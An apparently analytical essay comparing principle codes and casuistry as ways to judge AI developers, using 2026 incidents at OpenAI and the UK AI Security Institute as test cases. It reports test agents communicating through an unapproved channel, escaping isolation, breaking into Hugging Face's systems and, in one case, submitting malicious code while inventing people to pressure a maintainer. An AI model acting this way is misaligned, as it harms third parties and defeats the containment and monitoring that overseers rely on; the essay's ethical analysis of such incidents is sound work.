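# Case-based reasoning and principle codes as ways of judging AI developers' conduct

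## What it means to judge an AI developer, and two incidents to test the methods on

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide how to train and test them, which protections to switch on, and what to tell the public when something goes wrong. When a system causes harm or comes close to it, somebody has to decide whether the developer acted wrongly. This may be a court, a regulator, an outside investigator or the company's own board. They can compare the developer's acts with cases whose verdict nearly everyone accepts, follow what earlier judges ruled, or measure the acts against a written code. Medical ethicists, common-law courts and professional bodies worked out these methods long before AI developers existed.

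### Developer conduct and system behaviour

Developer conduct is what the people and the company that build an AI system decide, do, omit and disclose. System behaviour is what the software then does. Accounts of incidents often combine the two in one sentence. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, opened a story in August 2026 by reporting that the company Anthropic's AI agent (a system that works through a task over many steps by itself) had sent phishing emails to real programmers during a British government test. The agent's actions are system behaviour. To judge the conduct, a reader still has to ask, for example, who had connected the agent to the internet, who was watching it, and what they had reason to expect.

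Similar behaviour by AI models can follow from very different human decisions. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that models under security testing had targeted real computer systems. OpenAI had meant to keep its models off the internet, but they got online through a previously unknown software flaw. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its Claude models got online because of a configuration error in a third party's test environment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had given the models internet access on purpose. Judging the people involved therefore means asking different questions in each case: how hard OpenAI had looked for flaws, who had checked the configuration, and whether AISI's reasons for allowing access were still good ones.

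### Blame, liability and the lesson for next time

Suppose staff at a developer see a warning during a test, fix what they think is the fault and restart the test, and the system then damages another firm's servers. Whether the staff deserve moral blame depends on what they knew, what they should have found out and what excuse they had. Blame applies most naturally to people, and philosophers dispute whether a company can deserve it in addition to its staff.

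Legal liability concerns whether a court may order someone to pay, to stop or to accept punishment. In the common law of negligence, the claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused damage. A company may have to pay for what its employees did in the course of their work, even if its directors knew nothing about it.

An inquiry can establish what should change next time without finding a culprit. The Decoder reported that after an incident METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would want to know which models took part, which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the causes. Full answers to these questions could still leave open whether anyone had done wrong.

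People call a company "responsible" in all three senses, and so they confuse the verdicts. The verdicts differ most clearly after a near miss. With no damage there is usually no negligence claim, but the people involved may deserve as much blame as if the damage had happened, and the lesson may be the same. If a mistake was honest and unavoidable, nobody is to blame for it, but there is still something to learn from it.

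### Clear cases, binding precedent, written codes

A case here is a particular set of facts about who did what, which someone has judged or must judge. Casuistry is moral reasoning that starts from clear cases. A developer that knows its product injures people, hides the reports and keeps selling it is a paradigm case of wrongdoing, because nearly everyone accepts the verdict. A developer whose product fails because of a flaw that no test at the time could have found is a fair paradigm of innocence. Most real developers fall between the two, and the casuist asks which they resemble more and in what respects. Much of the method's appeal is that people who disagree about moral theory can still agree about the paradigms, but it is difficult to decide which similarities matter.

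A precedent is an earlier ruling that later judges must follow or distinguish. To distinguish a precedent is to show that the new case differs from it in a way that matters. Unlike a paradigm case, which persuades only as long as people agree with it, a precedent binds even judges who think it mistaken. The method therefore needs someone with the authority to give rulings, and a record of what they ruled and why.

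A principle code is a written set of principles, often with rules under them, and a judge who uses one starts from these general standards. A principle, such as "avoid harm", counts for or against an act without settling the matter alone, whereas a rule, such as "report within 72 hours", settles it when the rule's conditions are met. Principles can conflict in a single case. For instance, being open about an attack may conflict with avoiding harm if the published details would help the next attacker, and the judge then has to decide which principle takes priority.

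### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. OpenAI built both models and ran the test itself.

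The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August contains the fullest chronology of what its staff saw and did.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents through an unapproved channel, and sees agents using the internet where OpenAI had disallowed it |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to ExploitGym and to the message channel. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
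| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have gained administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unknown party |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its own tests with the intrusion. It informs Hugging Face and halts ExploitGym |
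| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI's staff had seen forbidden internet access some six weeks before the break-in, and had seen the message channel twice. Yet according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the 5 July response were unaware of the channel and of what it meant. Whether "OpenAI knew" depends on whether a judge may combine what different employees knew. Someone assigning moral blame will hesitate to do that, since each person may have known only part of it. For someone looking for lessons, the finding is that the knowledge was scattered. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a shorter account for general readers published the same day, it wrote "should have", which, unlike "could have", admits a fault.

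OpenAI kept one main safeguard on, an isolated environment meant to cut the agents off from the internet and, for the most part, from each other. It had switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from pursuing dangerous cyber activity. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had intentionally left its deployment safeguards off because it wanted to test cyber abilities. That is a reasonable ground for removing filters, which would spoil a measurement of how well a model attacks, but a much weaker one for going without a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and alerts staff. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but had not extended them to these tests. It later estimated that its monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is for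 the system it had in late August, so it may overstate what the monitoring available in July could have done.

Hugging Face bore most of the harm, and OpenAI's own customers lost nothing. OpenAI reported that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, taken production credentials, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data, including users' files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. The company had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and call in forensic specialists, and it reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI also reported smaller intrusions during the attack, in which its models entered four accounts on four other services.

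OpenAI was quick to disclose the link between its tests and the break-in, going public within about a day of finding it, but slow to disclose earlier events. Neither its first statement nor the updates it added on 28 and 29 July mentioned the late-May sighting or the advice of 27 June. At Black Hat, a security conference, the company discussed some of the earlier activity, and it published the whole chronology on 26 August. The chronology is candid for a company's account of itself, but OpenAI has a legal interest in how it reads; California sued the company over the attack in November, the Los Angeles Times reported.

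Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report. They spent six days at OpenAI's premises and drew on some 1,300 records of agent runs. They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. These findings concern the agents' behaviour. The investigators' remit did not include OpenAI's earlier training incidents, its own investigation, its planned remedies or checking the claims in its report. OpenAI set the dates they covered and could redact non-public information, although they stated that, except where they noted it, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders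 in future, and that this had affected judgment calls in the drafting, though they stood by their findings. A judge must therefore rely on OpenAI's own account of its decisions of late May, 27 June and 7 July.

One of OpenAI's reforms turned a principle into a rule. On 27 June the on-call staff had to judge whether an alert was serious enough to stop a test. OpenAI now expects responders to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

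### The AISI incident

AISI tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, and in the second incident it, rather than the developers, was operating the models. According to its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, AISI had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

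AISI had considered and accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker. It admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It could have used finer network controls, since it already did so in all its other evaluations. It also had some outside warning. OpenAI's statement of 21 July, four days before the unsanctioned actions began, described a real break-in by models under test and cited AISI's own research on how long such models could keep up a complex operation. Four days is not long to change a testing programme, so a fair judge would probably criticise AISI more for the old decision than for its conduct in those four days. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs a faulty prompt implied that the task had no solution within its limits, though some agents misbehaved without that prompt.

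The virtual machines separating the agents from AISI's other systems stayed on, as did the Institute's general security monitoring. No agent tried to escape the virtual machines. The monitoring raised the alarm on 28 July, and staff ended every run within about an hour. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, as a trusted tester may, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise while it ran. As at OpenAI, the wish to measure full ability explains why the filters were off but not why there was no such monitoring.

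Anthropic's relevant conduct came earlier, in how it trained the model and on what terms it let a tester remove the filters. The October research bears on the training. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replays of the exercise for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. A judge would want to know whether Anthropic could have discovered this before handing the model over. The October experiments do not settle that, because the researchers already knew which scenario to build.

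How much harm resulted depends on what counts as harm. In August AISI reported that it had found no real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some actions had had a limited effect. In its follow-up of 23 October, AISI (2026) stated flatly that there had been no such harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published the same day, reported that the unsanctioned actions had "impacted real people and organizations" in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Both statements can be true, because a maintainer had to deal with a campaign of invented people, but the code never got in.

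AISI told GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts the project, before it told the public, and it published a week after the alarm. It also said it planned to commission an independent review from METR, with the scope still under discussion. The October analyses by AISI and Anthropic are mainly about why the model acted as it did. AISI itself is the main source on its choices about internet access and monitoring.

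### Why these two incidents

In both incidents, agents in a security test with the usual filters off went outside their task and acted against third parties, but the organisations behind them had quite different roles. OpenAI built the models, ran the test, tried to block internet access and had warnings from its own earlier runs. AISI built none of the models and allowed internet access as a matter of policy, as part of its public job of looking for dangerous behaviour. Anthropic built the model that made most of the attempts to cause damage, but was not running the test. Hugging Face lost credentials and private data, while the software project on GitHub lost nothing that AISI could find.

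Whichever method a judge uses, they have to decide which of these differences count, and the difference in harm is difficult to judge. AISI wrote that in several instances the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. If the maintainer had been tired that day and approved the code, all of AISI's earlier decisions would still have been the same.

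## How a verdict is drawn from principles

Someone who judges OpenAI or AISI by a principle code has to get from a general standard such as "avoid harm" to a verdict on what particular people did in the summer of 2026. Medical ethicists have argued for more than forty years about how to do this. Their debate centres on *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which the American ethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress first published in 1979 and have revised ever since.

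### Four principles, none ranked above the others

Beauchamp and Childress judge medical conduct by four principles, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* briefly defines. Autonomy is the value of directing one's own life and choices. Beneficence is the value of improving other people's welfare, and non-maleficence is the value of not imposing harm on them. Justice is the value of giving each person their due. The Belmont Report, written earlier by a US government commission, gives a similar but shorter list for research on human subjects.

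All four principles bear on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's agents copied private data belonging to people who had not agreed to take part in a test, which counts against OpenAI under autonomy. Hugging Face had to repair the damage, which counts against OpenAI under non-maleficence and arguably under justice, since OpenAI gained the knowledge while another company was harmed. Beneficence counts in OpenAI's favor, because it ran such tests to learn what its models could do and which safeguards a released model would need.

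Beauchamp is a rule-utilitarian, who looks for the rules that would do the most good if people generally followed them. Childress is a Christian deontologist, who holds that not all duties depend on consequences. They could agree on the principles without sharing an underlying theory, and so could their readers, which helps explain why the book spread so widely.

Beauchamp and Childress followed the British philosopher W. D. Ross in leaving their four principles unranked. Ross named about six basic duties, among them keeping promises, repairing wrongs and not injuring others. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, explains that for Ross each duty always counts for or against an act, even when a weightier duty defeats it in a particular case. A developer that rightly breaks a confidentiality agreement to warn the victims of an attack has still broken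 a promise, and may owe its client an explanation. Some critics have read Beauchamp and Childress as putting autonomy first, reflecting American values, but they reject that reading and insist that any of the four principles can be outweighed.

### From top-down application to reflective equilibrium

A diagram in the book's first edition gave many readers the impression that moral reasoning runs in one direction, with theory justifying principles, principles justifying rules, and rules justifying verdicts on particular cases. The philosopher John Arras illustrated the approach with a doctor who lies to a patient to cheer him up. Lying to patients is wrong, this doctor has lied to a patient, and so the doctor has done wrong. Arras recalled in *Principles and Particularity* (1994) that a physician who had just taken a week's course in bioethics told him the method was "really objective, based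 on principles, just like a science".

Arras pointed out that even this simple argument leaves out a competing principle, beneficence, since the doctor lied for the patient's benefit. The argument looks like a deduction only because American medicine had already decided, after a long struggle, that respecting the patient outweighs sparing the patient distress. Doctors in other countries were still arguing about this when Arras wrote.

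Advocates of case-based reasoning also objected to moving only from principles to verdicts. People are surer that slavery is wrong than of any theory that explains why, and the American philosopher John Rawls had called such confident verdicts "considered judgments". If a principle conflicts with one of them, the principle may need correcting. Beauchamp and Childress came to agree, and in later editions adopted Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?* describes the procedure in general terms. A person or group starts from their existing beliefs about a subject, looks for principles that account for those beliefs and yield judgments on new cases, and revises the beliefs or the principles when they conflict, until the whole is coherent.

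Suppose a judge starts with the principle that nobody should run a powerful AI model with its safety filters off, but also believes that AISI was generally right to remove filters when measuring how dangerous a model is. The judge revises the principle to permit unfiltered testing in a contained environment. Next, the judge considers the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI believed its environment was contained. The judge may decide that containment is not enough and also require somebody to watch the test as it runs, then apply the revised principle to the next developer.

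If a verdict on a case can overturn a principle, it is unclear why a judge should give principles any special authority. Beauchamp and Childress answer that their four principles come from a "common morality", a core of norms that all morally serious people accept and that adjustment does not change. Arras doubted that any norms are exempt from revision. On his view, a verdict is justified by how well it fits with everything else people have good reason to believe about right conduct, including the principles.

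### The indeterminacy objection

Arras and other critics pressed a further objection, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A principle has no definite content until someone interprets it.
2. In hard cases two or more principles apply, and they favour different verdicts.
3. Nothing in the code ranks the principles.
4. Therefore, in a hard case, the verdict comes from the judge's own interpreting and weighing, and the code does not justify it.

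Arras's example of a severely impaired newborn, whose doctors must act in the child's "best interests", shows why principles need interpretation. Someone who holds that life is always a good will want treatment. Someone who cares only about pleasure and pain will want to know how much the child suffers. Someone who thinks a good life requires certain human capacities may favour stopping treatment even when there is no pain. All of them can sincerely invoke the same principle. In *A Critique of Principlism* (1990), the philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert charged that the principles serve only as chapter headings. A heading such as "Harm" identifies a subject to think about but does not supply a conclusion. The AISI incident supports this charge, since Anthropic and AISI agreed on what the agents had done to the software project's maintainer but described its effect on real people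 differently.

The premise that principles conflict does not hold in every case. No respectable principle justifies a developer's hiding reports of injuries, so the code adequately supports the verdict there. The objection concerns cases like the July incidents, in which the people who took the risk could point to a serious purpose.

A defender could reject the remaining premise by ranking the principles, as several philosophers have done. Furlan mentions Tristram Engelhardt, who put autonomy above beneficence, and Gert, Clouser and Charles Culver, who put non-maleficence above their other principles. Beauchamp and Childress doubt that any ranking would hold across the variety of real cases. Arras agreed that nobody had shown why one value should always take priority, and he added that even a shared theory would not end the disputes. People who accept the same theory can still disagree about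 how to value different lives, what consequences are likely, and how much risk it is rational to run. The last two disagreements matter a great deal for AI testing, which has no long record of accidents from which to calculate the odds.

Arras also noticed that the judge must describe a case before any principle can apply to it. Doctors who remove a feeding tube can be described as killing a patient or as withdrawing a treatment that has stopped helping, and most of the argument is over which description to use. OpenAI's decision to restart its tests on 7 July can also be described in two ways, since the company resumed work after repairing a fault and carried on after a warning.

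### Balancing and specification

Beauchamp and Childress accept that principles conflict, but say a judge can weigh them against one another in the circumstances of the case, which they call balancing. In a passage reproduced in *Compassionate Principlism*, they imagine a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library, but whose patient needs her to stay late. She considers how urgently the boy needs to go, whether they could go another time, and whether a colleague could take over. If the patient is likely to die without her, the patient's need weighs more.

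The example is persuasive because almost everyone already ranks a life above a trip to the library. But when two people weigh the same considerations and reach different verdicts, balancing offers no further way to settle the disagreement. The American philosopher Henry Richardson criticized balancing for its "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding".

Richardson proposed specification instead, in a 1990 paper titled *Specifying Norms as a Way to Resolve Concrete Ethical Problems*. The judge makes a principle more definite by adding who, what, when, where, by what means and to whom, until it is plain what the principle requires in the case at hand. Furlan sets out Richardson's conditions for doing this properly:

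- whatever satisfies the specific norm must also satisfy the general one;
- the new clauses must add substance, and must do more than carve out an exception;
- the clauses must be relevant to the original norm.

A general principle such as "respect autonomy" can be made more specific, for example as a duty to follow the instructions that patients wrote while they were still competent. Making principles more specific can also remove conflicts between them. If a patient refuses a useful treatment, autonomy and beneficence seem to conflict, but they may not once autonomy covers only competent refusals and beneficence covers only large and likely benefits.

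The American philosopher David DeGrazia brought the method into medical ethics in 1992. He and Richardson argued that its advantage is that the verdict remains tied to a principle, so anyone can trace how the judge reached it.

Arras replied that specification redescribes the problem without solving it. A judge needs a reason to add one clause rather than another, and that reason will usually be the value that conflicted with the principle. Someone who limits autonomy to competent refusals, for example, has already decided that an incompetent patient's welfare matters more than the patient's stated wishes. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) extends the criticism to both weighing and specifying, since each depends on a view of what is good and bad for people, which the four principles do not include. DeGrazia later set out a theory with such a view, together with Joseph Millum, in *Outline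 of the Dual Value Theory* (2021), which bases the specified principles on fundamental values.

Arras's reply is right, but specification still has an advantage over balancing because it produces a rule that other people can read, apply to the next case and criticise, whereas balancing produces a verdict on one case. Beauchamp and Childress similarly use balancing for particular cases and specification for policies.

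### Specifying "do not expose third parties to risk"

Non-maleficence covers imposing a risk of harm as well as causing harm. A judge of the Hugging Face incident can therefore start with the principle "do not expose third parties to risk" and choose clauses to add until the principle implies a verdict on whether OpenAI acted wrongly.

| Step | The norm after this step | Verdict on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
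| 1. By whom, to whom | A company testing an AI model must not expose people or organisations that have not agreed to the test to risk | Unclear, because almost any activity carries some risk |
| 2. What risk | A company testing a model's hacking ability must not expose such outsiders to any risk that the model will break into their systems | Wrong, as soon as the test began |
| 3. For what purpose | It may accept some risk of a break-in if it needs the test to learn how dangerous the model is and takes reasonable precautions | Depends on what is reasonable |
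| 4. When | If its staff have seen a model under test get online against the company's wishes, it must not resume such tests without a monitor able to catch this happening again | Wrong, from 7 July |

The clauses in step 1 are fairly unobjectionable. They cover Hugging Face and its customers. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported, from the company's statement, that the agents accessed five of their datasets. The clauses leave out the damage the agents did to OpenAI's own research systems. Step 2 narrows the subject to break-ins, where a company that obeys the norm also obeys the original principle, as Richardson requires.

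Step 2 is too strict. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, and no company can be certain that its test environment has none. Taken literally, the norm would limit these tests to machines with no connection to anything else, or end them. But third parties also have an interest in the tests, because if a company releases a model without finding out how well it can attack computers, criminals may find out first. People who want to stop the test and people who want to run it can therefore both appeal to the safety of third parties, and ranking non-maleficence first would not settle their disagreement.

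In step 3, the judge chooses to treat knowledge about dangerous models as worth some risk to people who never agreed to bear it. Nothing in "do not expose third parties to risk" implies this. A company can obey the new norm and still expose outsiders to risk, so the step breaks Richardson's first condition, and it looks very much like the bare exception that the second condition rules out. A defender of specification could answer that the principle was never absolute and always meant "unreasonable" risk. That is a fair reading, but deciding which risks are unreasonable then requires settling the whole dispute about how much testing is worth.

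OpenAI has given research speed different weight at different times. In its first statement after the incident, OpenAI wrote that it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". Research speed had been equally at stake when OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July.

Step 4 decides the case against OpenAI, which restarted the tests after the late-May sighting without the monitor the norm requires. But the judge could instead write in step 4 that a company may resume testing once it has repaired the faults its responders found, which would fit the norm in step 3 equally well. OpenAI's security team had blocked a known route to administrator control, removed exposed credentials and then rebuilt the service. Under that wording, the people who responded on 5 July probably did what they should have. The principle gives no reason to prefer either wording. A judge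 who prefers the stricter one thinks a warning should slow testing more, and ought to argue for that openly. The phrase "its staff" also implies, without argument, that the whole company knew what one team had seen.

Step 4 would not apply to AISI, because it had given its agents internet access on purpose and they never got online against its wishes. Most people would find it odd for a norm to condemn a tester whose barrier failed but not one that put up no barrier. In reflective equilibrium, that oddity is a reason to rewrite the clause, perhaps to cover any tester who lets a model with its filters off reach the internet unwatched.

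### What principles do well

OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". If that is even roughly true, a judge who relied on close past cases would have had very few, but the principle against exposing third parties to risk applied from the first day. It gave the judge a reason to hold the break-in against OpenAI and left the company to offer a good reason in its defence. Arras sharply criticized the claims made for principles but still thought them useful as a moral compass. His example was medical confidentiality, where the principle makes it wrong for a doctor to reveal a patient's secrets without a good reason. A company whose tests endanger strangers has a similar burden to explain itself, even when the final verdict is uncertain.

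Principles can also be used to criticise habits that a whole profession shares. When California sued OpenAI in November, a company spokesperson replied that the state appeared to be singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reply has some force if the standard is what other careful developers do, but much less if the standard is a principle, because every major lab could be breaking it at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a worry that casuists who work without independent principles can only refine people's existing responses, and so are badly placed to criticise an accepted practice. Principles can have the same problem. For example, doctors once interpreted beneficence as permission to lie to patients, though the patients could object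 by appealing to the principle of autonomy.

A published principle also gives notice. Developers can read it before they act, and the public can hold them to it without knowing any moral theory, which matters if a public body is to give the verdict. How much notice they get depends on how specific the principle is beforehand. On 7 July, the people at OpenAI could not have used "Do not expose third parties to risk" to decide whether to restart the tests. They could have used the norm in step 4, but only if someone had already written it down. A judge who writes the norm afterwards knows the outcome and can hardly help choosing clauses that fit it. OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for its responders avoids this problem because its staff know the limit before the next alert.

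## How a verdict is drawn from clear cases: casuistry in bioethics

Casuists start from cases that people judged earlier and ask how closely the new case resembles them. This lets them avoid fitting a norm to a known outcome.

Catholic theologians practised casuistry (from *casus*, the Latin for "case") most intensively in the sixteenth century, when trade and exploration raised questions that older rules had not been written to address. For centuries people had understood a papal ruling of 1237 to forbid marine insurance. By the early 1500s a ban on insuring voyages to the Americas had become unthinkable, and merchants petitioned university teachers to settle the question. Casuistry later fell into disrepute, and the American bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the British-born philosopher Stephen Toulmin set out to rehabilitate it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988).

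### From a clear case to a hard one

Jonsen and Toulmin hold that moral understanding lies mainly in typical examples of fairness, cruelty or truth-telling, whose merits even a small child "knows at a glance". The casuist reasons from such examples to other cases in six steps. In an example from Arras, the medical director of a reputable nursing home wants to learn why patients with Alzheimer's disease refuse food, but the patients can no longer give informed consent to a study.

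1. **Sort the case by type.** This one belongs with research on people who have not consented to it.
2. **Fix the paradigm case.** For this type it is the lethal experiments in which Nazi doctors exposed prisoners to extreme cold.
3. **State the maxim.** A maxim is a short general saying that the paradigm illustrates, here that research requires the subject's free and informed consent.
4. **Describe the circumstances.** The Nazi doctors used enslaved prisoners in death camps. The director would film patients at their meals, in a regulated home, with their families' consent and an ethics committee watching.
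5. **Move outward by analogy.** The casuist takes cases of growing difficulty, such as research on children, and asks each time whether the changed circumstances weaken the maxim.
6. **State how confident the verdict is.** The verdict on the Nazi doctors is certain. Arras says only that the nursing-home study might be far enough from them to go ahead without the patients' own consent.

The maxim about consent has no fixed weight before step 4. In a 2004 oral history recorded by HHS, the US health department, Jonsen compared moral principles to the Bill of Rights. Nobody ranks those rights, and when two conflict, a court decides between them on the facts. Someone who balances principles also looks at the facts, but a casuist has to name an earlier case and show how the new one differs, so other people can check the comparison.

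### The commission that agreed on cases

The book grew out of Jonsen and Toulmin's work for the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which advised the US government on research ethics from 1974 to 1978. Jonsen was one of its eleven commissioners and Toulmin was on its staff. The commission's *Belmont Report* lists among the members the chief of staff of a Boston women's hospital, a behavioural biologist, a law professor and the president of the National Council of Negro Women. The commission first considered research on fetuses, then research on children, prisoners and people with mental impairments.

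Toulmin noticed that the commissioners agreed more readily about which research was acceptable than about why. In his 1981 account, which Benjamin (1995) quotes in *The Value of Consensus*, the Catholics appealed to Catholic principles and the humanists to humanist ones, but they endorsed the same detailed recommendations. Toulmin told HHS in 2004, however, that perhaps two of the eleven commissioners dissented on each topic.

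He and Jonsen concluded from this that if people with different principles reach the same verdict, their confidence must come from the cases themselves, because they cannot all have derived the verdict from the same principle. If they are right, a group of judges can reach sound verdicts without first agreeing on a theory.

The first part of the inference is weak because two people can validly reach the same conclusion from different premises. John Rawls called such agreement an "overlapping consensus". Each commissioner may therefore have reasoned from principles. Beauchamp, who wrote the first draft of the Belmont Report as a staff member, gave evidence for both readings. He told HHS that he kept checking his draft against the Commission's reports on particular topics, which suggests that he fitted the principles to the verdicts. But he also said that the draft explained principles the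 Commission had been working from.

The witnesses also disagree about how much the commissioners used a paradigm case. The obvious candidate was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to follow the disease. Toulmin thought it gave the commissioners something to compare harder cases with, and Jonsen called it a "constant echo". Beauchamp remembered it as a warning flag that did little to help them decide about fetuses, children or prisoners. Toulmin also misremembered the study, describing it as one in which researchers injected Black patients with cancerous substances. The error does not change his verdict on Tuskegee, but a casuist who relied on his memory of the study would compare new cases with the wrong circumstances, so paradigm cases need a written record.

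Agreement within an appointed committee is also weaker evidence than agreement among people at large. Benjamin thinks a committee's agreement carries moral weight if its members cover the relevant expertise and viewpoints, consider every reasonable position and reach agreement without anyone dominating. He warns that those who appoint a committee may shape it to serve their own interests, and that the wish for unanimity can keep members from voicing doubts. Advisory bodies have a practical reason to want unanimity, since they can only persuade. The National Commission's membership was fairly broad, but Beauchamp recalled that most of the working hours were spent outside its meetings, among the staff and leaders. When he objected that the report confused respect for persons with beneficence, the chairman did not want to discuss it.

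Other committees have failed to agree on cases. In 1988 a US panel on transplanting fetal tissue reached its verdict only by majority, as Childress recounts in *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel*. Benjamin describes a hospital committee that spent two years on whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses may refuse a lifesaving blood transfusion, then gave up on writing a policy. Some members regarded the fetus as a second patient and others did not, and examining the cases more closely could not settle that disagreement. The National Commission itself nearly deadlocked over research in an emergency, such as polio, that would expose children to more than minimal risk without benefiting them. Jonsen said that one would have to wait for an actual emergency and judge it then.

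The Commission's experience therefore supports a more modest claim, that a mixed group whose members already agree about the nearest clear cases can often reach a verdict without agreeing on the reasons for it. A panel judging AI developers could probably reach a verdict this way on a company that hid injuries. It would have more trouble deciding how much risk to strangers a safety test is worth, because its members would disagree from the start.

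### How the description of a case can settle the verdict

Casuists need somebody's account of the facts, and Arras showed how much a verdict can depend on that account by telling one patient's story twice. The first version is a few sentences long, like most cases in the bioethics literature of the time. Mr Jones, a drug user with HIV, has tuberculosis that resists several drugs. He keeps leaving his room in a Bronx hospital to wander the corridors and lobby, and the staff fear that he will infect other people. A reader who knows only this will class the case with quarantine, where the paradigm is a contagious person who endangers everyone nearby, and will probably think it right to lock him in.

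In the second version, staff had promised the patient a television and a telephone. Neither was connected, so he went looking for them. His isolation room was cold because of its ventilation, and the hospital was short of blankets. Nurses took away his clothes to stop him wandering, and a junior doctor had him handcuffed to the bed by his hands and feet. The doctor in charge of him, who was pregnant and afraid of infection, had never spoken to him, and the hospital had no adequate masks for its staff. The patient refused one drug when staff gave it as a painful injection into a muscle, but accepted it through a vein. About a week after his admission, the hospital moved him to a warmer room with a working television and telephone. He became more cooperative for a time, though he later talked of leaving and pulled out his drips.

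The longer version doesn't make it safe for him to walk through the lobby, but it lets a reader compare the case with another type, in which an institution neglects someone in its care and then punishes him for objecting. It also suggests a remedy, a decent room, which the question about locking him in had left out. Arras thought that doctors and nurses alone would probably have produced something like the short version, and that a social worker could have supplied much of what it lacked.

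Arras recommended long descriptions, which he called "thick". These can also steer a reader, because whoever writes one chooses the details, and most of Arras's details win sympathy for the patient. Letting people on each side add facts is better protection against this. A judge who has to rely on OpenAI's own account of its decisions is in roughly the same position as a reader of Arras's case who has only the hospital staff's notes.

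### Objections and replies

The French philosopher Blaise Pascal did most to ruin casuistry's reputation in the 1650s, when he attacked Jesuit confessors for using it to excuse almost anything. One complaint, repeated in Morgan's *On Casuistry* (2020), was that rich donors to the order received light penances, or none, for serious offences. Pascal also attacked the doctrine that a person may safely act on any opinion a respected theologian has defended, even if the opposite opinion has better support. A developer's lawyers could do something similar by searching for one old case in which a company escaped blame. Jonsen and Toulmin answer that Pascal exposed an abuse of the method. That is fair, but the method still needs a safeguard. The casuist should have to follow the closest paradigm, and say how close it is, even when a more convenient one would also be defensible. Toulmin pointed out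 that moralists can also be too strict. Medieval writers counted "scrupulosity", or blaming oneself needlessly, as a sin.

Some defenders of casuistry answer the charge that it cannot criticise accepted practice by giving casuists two powers that common-law judges have. A casuist may distinguish a paradigm, adding a condition to its maxim that leaves the original verdict standing, or may overrule it. The history of marine insurance suggests that accepted verdicts can change in this way. But a casuist needs a reason to overrule, which has to come from another paradigm or from a principle. A casuist who took every paradigm from AI companies might find nothing odd in testing a model with its filters off and nobody watching, but would notice the lack of supervision if they also knew how hospitals supervise dangerous experiments.

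A harder problem is that any two cases share countless features, and casuistry seems to offer no way to choose which ones matter. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar give part of an answer with a story from wartime Norway. Jan Baalsrud, a resistance fighter fleeing the Nazis, collapsed at a family's door. The mother thought they must surrender him, because the Nazis would kill them all if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if Marius were the fugitive. She could find no difference that mattered between the two young men, and changed her mind.

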